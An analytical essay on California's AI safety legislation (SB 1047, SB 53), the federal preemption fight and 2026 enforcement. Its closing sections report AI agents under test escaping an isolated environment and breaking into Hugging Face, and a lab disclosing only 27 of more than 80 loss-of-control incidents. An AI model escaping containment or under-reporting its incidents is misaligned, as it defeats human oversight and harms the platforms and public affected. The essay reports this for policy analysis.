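David Rubenstein agreed with Rozenshtein that the question was political. Rozenshtein had said in the July episode that he did not think SB 1047 was unconstitutional. The most likely challenge would have relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits state interference with interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. Rozenshtein thought it would be hard to show that California had violated it under current Supreme Court precedent.

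But if California was free to act, Rubenstein argued, then stopping it was also a political choice, and members of Congress would have to justify that choice to voters in their own states. He compared AI with data privacy. Industry had long fought a national privacy law, which left the matter to the states, and about 14 had passed their own laws. When Congress took up the subject again, preemption helped defeat the bill, because states with strong protections did not want to lose them to a weaker federal law. He advised the AI industry to seek a federal law soon, before the states had many AI laws of their own to defend.

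Rubenstein also thought state laws could satisfy more people than one national law that half the country disliked, because red and blue states could each choose their own rules. In about 40 states, one party controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers, so those states could pass laws on issues that had deadlocked Congress. The argument works well for rules on the use of AI in hiring, but less well for SB 1047, because a Texan who disliked the bill would still have been using models built to comply with it.

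His other point was that a state bill can start a national debate. People all over the world were arguing about SB 1047 because California might pass it, whereas everyone knew that Congress would not pass anything similar soon. Rozenshtein took the same attention as a reason for Congress to decide, since a state bill that interests so many outsiders may well have more effect outside the state than inside it. The attention is decent evidence that the bill would have had effects beyond California, but it does not show that Congress would have held the debate if California had not considered a bill.

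Rubenstein also predicted that Congress might override state laws as part of a deal that replaced them with federal rules, but he did not see how it could "evacuate the entire field" of AI safety and forbid the states to fill it.

### Wiener's answers in 2024 and 2025

Wiener agreed in August 2024 that Congress should handle AI safety. He had written California's net neutrality law in 2018, the year the state also passed a data privacy law, and six years later Congress had not passed a law on either issue. Congress could override SB 1047 at any time by passing an AI safety law, but he would not stop just because members had introduced some AI bills. He said that hardly any developers in Iowa or Louisiana would spend the $100 million that brought a model under the bill.

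In October 2025, Frazier and colleagues interviewed Wiener about SB 53. Frazier pointed out that some states had tried to apply their abortion laws to people elsewhere, and that defenders of reproductive rights had objected that those states should regulate only within their own borders. He asked why California could then make AI rules that it knew would affect the whole country.

Wiener answered that California was setting conditions for companies that did business there, whereas the other states wanted to imprison people in California for helping someone get an abortion. He also said that imprisoning those people was bad and that protecting the public from chemical weapons was good. This second answer would not persuade anyone who disagreed with him about abortion, and it is not about the limits of state power. The first is much better, because a company can avoid the rules by staying out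 of the California market. In practice, though, no large lab would give up that market or build a separate model for it, so the rules would still affect what people in other states use.

By then Rozenshtein described himself as somewhere between full preemption and none. He was happy for states to regulate data centres or the use of AI in renting and employment. He still thought frontier development was a matter for Congress, because it affects Minnesotans as much as Californians. He said California could regulate the labs mostly because they had chosen to develop their models there. That is doubtful, because Wiener's bills applied to companies that did business in California, wherever they were based. Any large state could write a similar law, which makes California's position less special and the patchwork problem worse.

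Wiener accepted that 50 different sets of rules would not be ideal and wanted states to coordinate. He worried about a weak federal law that would override stronger state laws.

### Federal preemption since 2025

In May 2025, Congress considered a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This was far broader than Ball and Rozenshtein's proposal. Hester and Marcus (2025), in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees*, objected that the ban offered no federal rules in return. It would also have blocked 20 states' laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, which have nothing to do with how labs build frontier models. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist, thought the ban probably conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the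 powers not given to the federal government, and they expected years of lawsuits over this. Their constitutional argument was weaker, because Congress has power over interstate commerce.

The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Lawfare's first Scaling Laws episode, *The AI Moratorium Goes Down in Flames* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), covered the moratorium's confusing language, the Republican split over technology policy and whether Congress was broken or had chosen not to act. The vote confirmed Rubenstein's prediction from a year earlier. It also makes Congress's silence harder to read as a decision that nobody should regulate AI, though senators who voted no could still have favoured narrower preemption.

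President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as replying that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal scheme. Wiener had seen an earlier version of this tactic when the Federal Communications Commission repealed its own net neutrality rules and tried to forbid states from writing any, a ban that a court overturned.

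Despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI by June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

### Bullock on the Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act was the first serious attempt at the kind of deal Rubenstein had described. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft combined the federal safety rules Trahan wanted with the preemption Obernolte wanted.

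Bullock, writing in Lawfare that July, called the federal bill's safety provisions by far the best introduced in Congress. Developers would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, much as SB 53 requires, and submit to independent audits. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year and the power to license auditors. Under Illinois's law, by contrast, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Bullock expected this to reward auditors who cause the least trouble. His reasoning that no state can run a programme this complicated as well as the federal government could supports Ball and Rozenshtein's argument about expertise.

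Bullock also thought the federal government would intervene whether or not Congress passed a law. In June the administration had used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. He wanted a statute so that officials would not have to improvise.

Even so, Bullock judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written. For three years it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, a phrase that no existing federal law uses. The draft defined development to include fine-tuning and pre-release testing. He expected courts to look at what a state law did in practice, as the Supreme Court had when California banned the sale of certain meat. The Court held that the sales ban was in effect an order to slaughterhouses, whose regulation federal law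 reserved to the federal government.

On this reading, the preemption would cover much more than catastrophic risk. Texas forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, and Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override that law. It might also override state rules on chatbots for children, if a company could only practically comply by retraining its model. Ball and Rozenshtein had accepted such overlaps between model-level and use-level rules as a drawback in 2024. Bullock considered the drawback too serious, and he was even more concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029 as models became more dangerous. He would have accepted federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

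### Where preemption stands in December 2026

The next version of the bill, the FRONTIER Act, came close to that. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in the three areas Bullock had listed. States could keep general laws, protections for minors, rules for companies and people who use AI, and conditions on their own purchases. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could demand a quick hearing. Such a rule would have been relevant to the Fable case, though whether it would have covered export controls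 depends on the reason the government gave.

None of this is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a separate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. By early December, Congress had still not passed a statute overriding state AI laws.

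Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January. In Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would also have to get past President Trump, whose administration prefers light regulation.

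On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", under which state laws would survive if they protected people more than the federal act did. This would answer Wiener's objection to weak federal laws but not Ball and Rozenshtein's objection, because California could still set stricter rules that in practice applied to everyone.

Somebody would also have to decide which laws are more protective, and open-weight models would be a difficult case. A state ban on releasing the weights of very capable models would make it harder for criminals to remove the models' safeguards, but it would also stop outside researchers from examining the models for dangers the developer missed.

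## The veto and the 2025 law that followed

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, so his veto did not rest on a belief that AI safety belonged to Congress. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and that developers had to adopt safety protocols.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that a law that didn't cover such models could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill didn't consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it held large systems to strict standards even for basic functions. This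 second complaint doesn't fit SB 1047 well, because a model that can help design a pathogen can do so through the same chat window people use to summarize emails.

In an episode on the veto with colleagues, Rozenshtein called Newsom's message "extremely puzzling". Newsom praised California's innovation and then faulted the bill for covering only the largest models. If that was a flaw, the obvious fix was to regulate more models, which would be harder on innovation. Rozenshtein wondered whether Newsom's national ambitions had played a part but said he had no idea.

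Newsom's veto message can be read as consistent. He asked whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks instead of its size, and a risk-based law could exempt harmless large models and cover dangerous small ones. But someone has to test a general-purpose model to find out how risky it is. SB 1047 used size to decide who had to test, and Newsom did not suggest another way to decide.

### What o1 did to the threshold

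Ball also found the message contradictory, but he thought Newsom had a point about thresholds. OpenAI had released its o1 models two weeks before the veto. Before answering, o1 spends between ten seconds and about two minutes writing thousands of words of reasoning that the user does not see. Its answers improve with more time to reason, even if the model gets no bigger, and a threshold based only on training does not count this computing. Ball said the o1 models led the benchmarks although they did not appear to meet SB 1047's threshold, and he suspected that the o1-mini version was surprisingly small.

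SB 53, the law Newsom signed in 2025, deals with part of this problem. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its cost test. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. OpenAI taught o1 to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply. Computing at the time of use still does not count, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside the law however much computing it uses for each answer.

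SB 53 also leaves out the small models Newsom had worried about. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need additional legislation. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, so SB 1047's narrow coverage was probably not the deciding reason for his veto.

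### What should replace the bill

Ball feared that Newsom's interest in how people used AI would lead to separate rules for dentistry, construction, plumbing and every other field before businesses had worked out what AI was good for. He cited Newsom's 2023 executive order, which made companies bidding for state contracts list their relevant uses of generative AI. Ball compared this to asking bidders to list all the ways they use computers, when some would find it easier to do the work on paper.

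Rozenshtein replied that regulation by use was "the only potential future". Lawyers who draft briefs with AI must make sure the cases they cite exist, and he thought regulators should go through other professions in the same way, weighing costs and benefits. Ball preferred to start from general laws on conduct and add to them only where experience showed a gap. His example was malicious deepfakes, because only some states already protect a person's likeness.

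The two approaches differed less than they seemed to. Rozenshtein's best example, lawyers' duty not to invent cases, is a rule on conduct that existed long before AI. Neither approach does much about a terrorist who uses a model to build a weapon, since the terrorist is already breaking the law.

For risks like that, Ball wanted disclosure first. The labs knew far more than he did about where AI was heading, and he thought published safety plans, audits of those plans and whistleblower protection would better inform the public debate. He suggested taking these ideas out of SB 1047 and passing them separately, preferably in Congress. Frazier wanted Congress to begin with an AI safety hotline and a right for lab employees to warn about dangers.

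### Why the fight grew so large

Frazier thought SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community, where people who did not support the bill could expect a cool reception. On social media, people accused opponents of favouring the end of the world and supporters of hating innovation.

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues in an October 2025 interview that he had expected an ordinary technology bill, with some opposition and negotiation. Then a few big accelerationist accounts, run by people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, "had a meltdown" about it on Twitter. He thought people projected their hopes and fears onto the bill, and that both supporters and opponents described something much bigger than what he had written. He found the fight "exceptionally painful" and lost some of his supporters over it, although polls put public support for the bill at nearly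 80 percent. Frazier was sceptical of such polls, which he compared to asking people whether quasars will end the world.

Ball was more critical of Wiener, saying that he and his allies were unwilling to change the bill's core provisions until the very end, so critics kept repeating the same objections. Wiener answered that he had sought comments before anyone was paying attention, and had made big amendments on open-source models and shutdowns once people were. Both can be right, because the liability standard and the proposed regulator stayed in the bill until August.

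Ball also thought the two sides disagreed about AI more than about the bill. He recalled that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety helped write the bill, had put the probability of doom at 80 percent. Anyone who believed that would accept almost any cost to developers, but few costs would seem justified to someone who thought the risk negligible. Rozenshtein put the probability at perhaps 5 percent, which he said was still a big problem.

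### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to recommend new legislation. According to Wiener, the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one more sympathetic member. While the group worked, Wiener introduced SB 53 with only the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the CalCompute public computing cluster and the whistleblower protections. According to Tran, the group's June 2025 final report called for "targeted interventions". Wiener added the report's recommendations to SB 53.

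The bill kept changing over the summer. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that applied to risks of more than 100 deaths and required incident reports to go to the attorney general. The final act lowered the figure to 50 and directed the reports to the Office of Emergency Services. Wiener said choosing an agency is one of the most annoying parts of legislating, because the agencies that make the most sense often do not want the job.

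Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In his signing statement he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. OpenAI, Meta and Google had lobbied against the bill and Anthropic had supported it. Tran notes that Ball and some other opponents of SB 1047 praised SB 53 as more balanced.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
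|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage from specified causes, or comparable harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from specified causes |
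| Duties | Test models, write and follow a safety protocol, take reasonable care, withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework; all frontier developers publish a report on each new model |
| Audits | Independent audit every year | None |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down all copies the developer controls | None |
| Liability | For failing to take reasonable care against critical harm | For breaking the disclosure rules or the developer's own framework |
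| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on critical risks |
| Public computing | CalCompute, subject to funding | CalCompute, subject to funding, with a plan due by January 2027 |
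| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to 10 percent of the cost of training computing, then 30 percent; injunctions | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |

Wiener called SB 1047 a liability law, which "didn't fly", and SB 53 largely a transparency law. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and SB 1047's cap for a first violation would have been at least ten times higher. SB 53 also includes two provisions that Wiener had refused Anthropic in 2024: a 15-day deadline for incident reports and whistleblower protection that covers only employees.

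Audits are the main item on Ball's list that did not make it into SB 53. A large developer only has to describe how it uses outside evaluators.

Tran thought the most novel part of SB 53 was a provision that lets California accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own, even if Congress has not overridden state law. She called this "cooperative AI federalism". The idea is useful, but the provision applies only to incident reports.

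Rozenshtein liked CalCompute but doubted that California could afford it when single training runs might soon cost billions of dollars. He did not want it to end up like the state's high-speed rail project. Wiener said that more than one University of California campus had offered to host it, but admitted that the state still had to find the money.

### Whether a company can say it has no safety policy

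In their own discussion of the act, Frazier and Rozenshtein had wondered whether a developer could comply by announcing that it had no safety policy. Rozenshtein asked Wiener, who agreed that it could. Wiener said a company that had decided to "blow it off" would have to say so publicly, and he expected the embarrassment to stop nearly all companies from doing this.

Wiener's answer is wrong for large developers. According to the California Legislature's digest, SB 53 requires them to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their frontier models. A large developer that said it had no policy would be admitting a violation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. The answer does not fit smaller developers either, because they have no duty to publish a framework, and so no duty to announce that they lack one.

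A large developer could still satisfy the act with a weak policy. The act lists subjects that the framework must address, including how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights and manages the dangers of using its own models internally. It sets no standard for any of them. A later analysis by the California State Assembly describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" developers manage catastrophic risk, which may be the source of Wiener's reading.

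Companies can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Wiener expected disputes over companies that "redact out everything". The act, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years.

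Rozenshtein then asked whether the reporting rules might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, a state can make businesses disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information if the disclosure serves a legitimate interest. Wiener called the decision terrible, then corrected himself and said he objected to how later courts had used it. As a San Francisco supervisor, he had passed a law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, and the city had to repeal it because it was losing in court. He argued that if safety disclosures were unconstitutional, the financial reports that companies file for investors would be too.

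Rozenshtein offered the defence that SB 53 only asked companies to report what they had already done, so a company that did not want to speculate about catastrophes could report that it had not done so. But this misreads the law, which requires large developers to adopt a safety framework. California could argue instead that requiring the framework regulates what a company does, and that publishing it then discloses a fact about the company. A developer might reply that its views on how AI could kill 50 people are neither factual nor uncontroversial.

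### SB 53 in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The dispute concerned the strongest part of SB 53, under which a company can write its own framework but can be penalized for not following it.

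In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53's incident reporting rules, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

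The act's definition of a critical safety incident explains much of this. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have been more likely to require a report, because its definition of a safety incident could cover a model acting on its own even if nobody was hurt.

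Large developers do have to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. These summaries are confidential, so they do little to support the informed public debate that Ball wanted.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The following month Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading AI companies to agree on a voluntary safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported. Wiener had meant SB 1047 to replace voluntary pledges of this kind.

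### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, using laws older and more general than SB 53. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit does not depend on SB 53, but SB 53 could still come up because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

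Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing while assuring the public that the tests were under strict control. He says OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. That accusation seems to fall under SB 53, but only if those policies were part of the published framework.

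The older laws also let Bonta seek more than the fines that SB 53 provides for. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The fines in this suit may be modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 such incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000, though it could instead count every misleading statement to the public.

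Xinhua also reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Bonta's investigation revealed the higher figure almost a year after a law meant to make the labs more transparent took effect. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

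A few days earlier, four nonprofits had made a similar argument in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, arguing that none of them could reliably control its models. Both cases support what Wiener told Lawfare in 2024, that existing law already exposed developers to broader claims than SB 1047 would have. No court has yet ruled on the merits of either case, and Lawfare does not appear to have covered Bonta's suit by early December.
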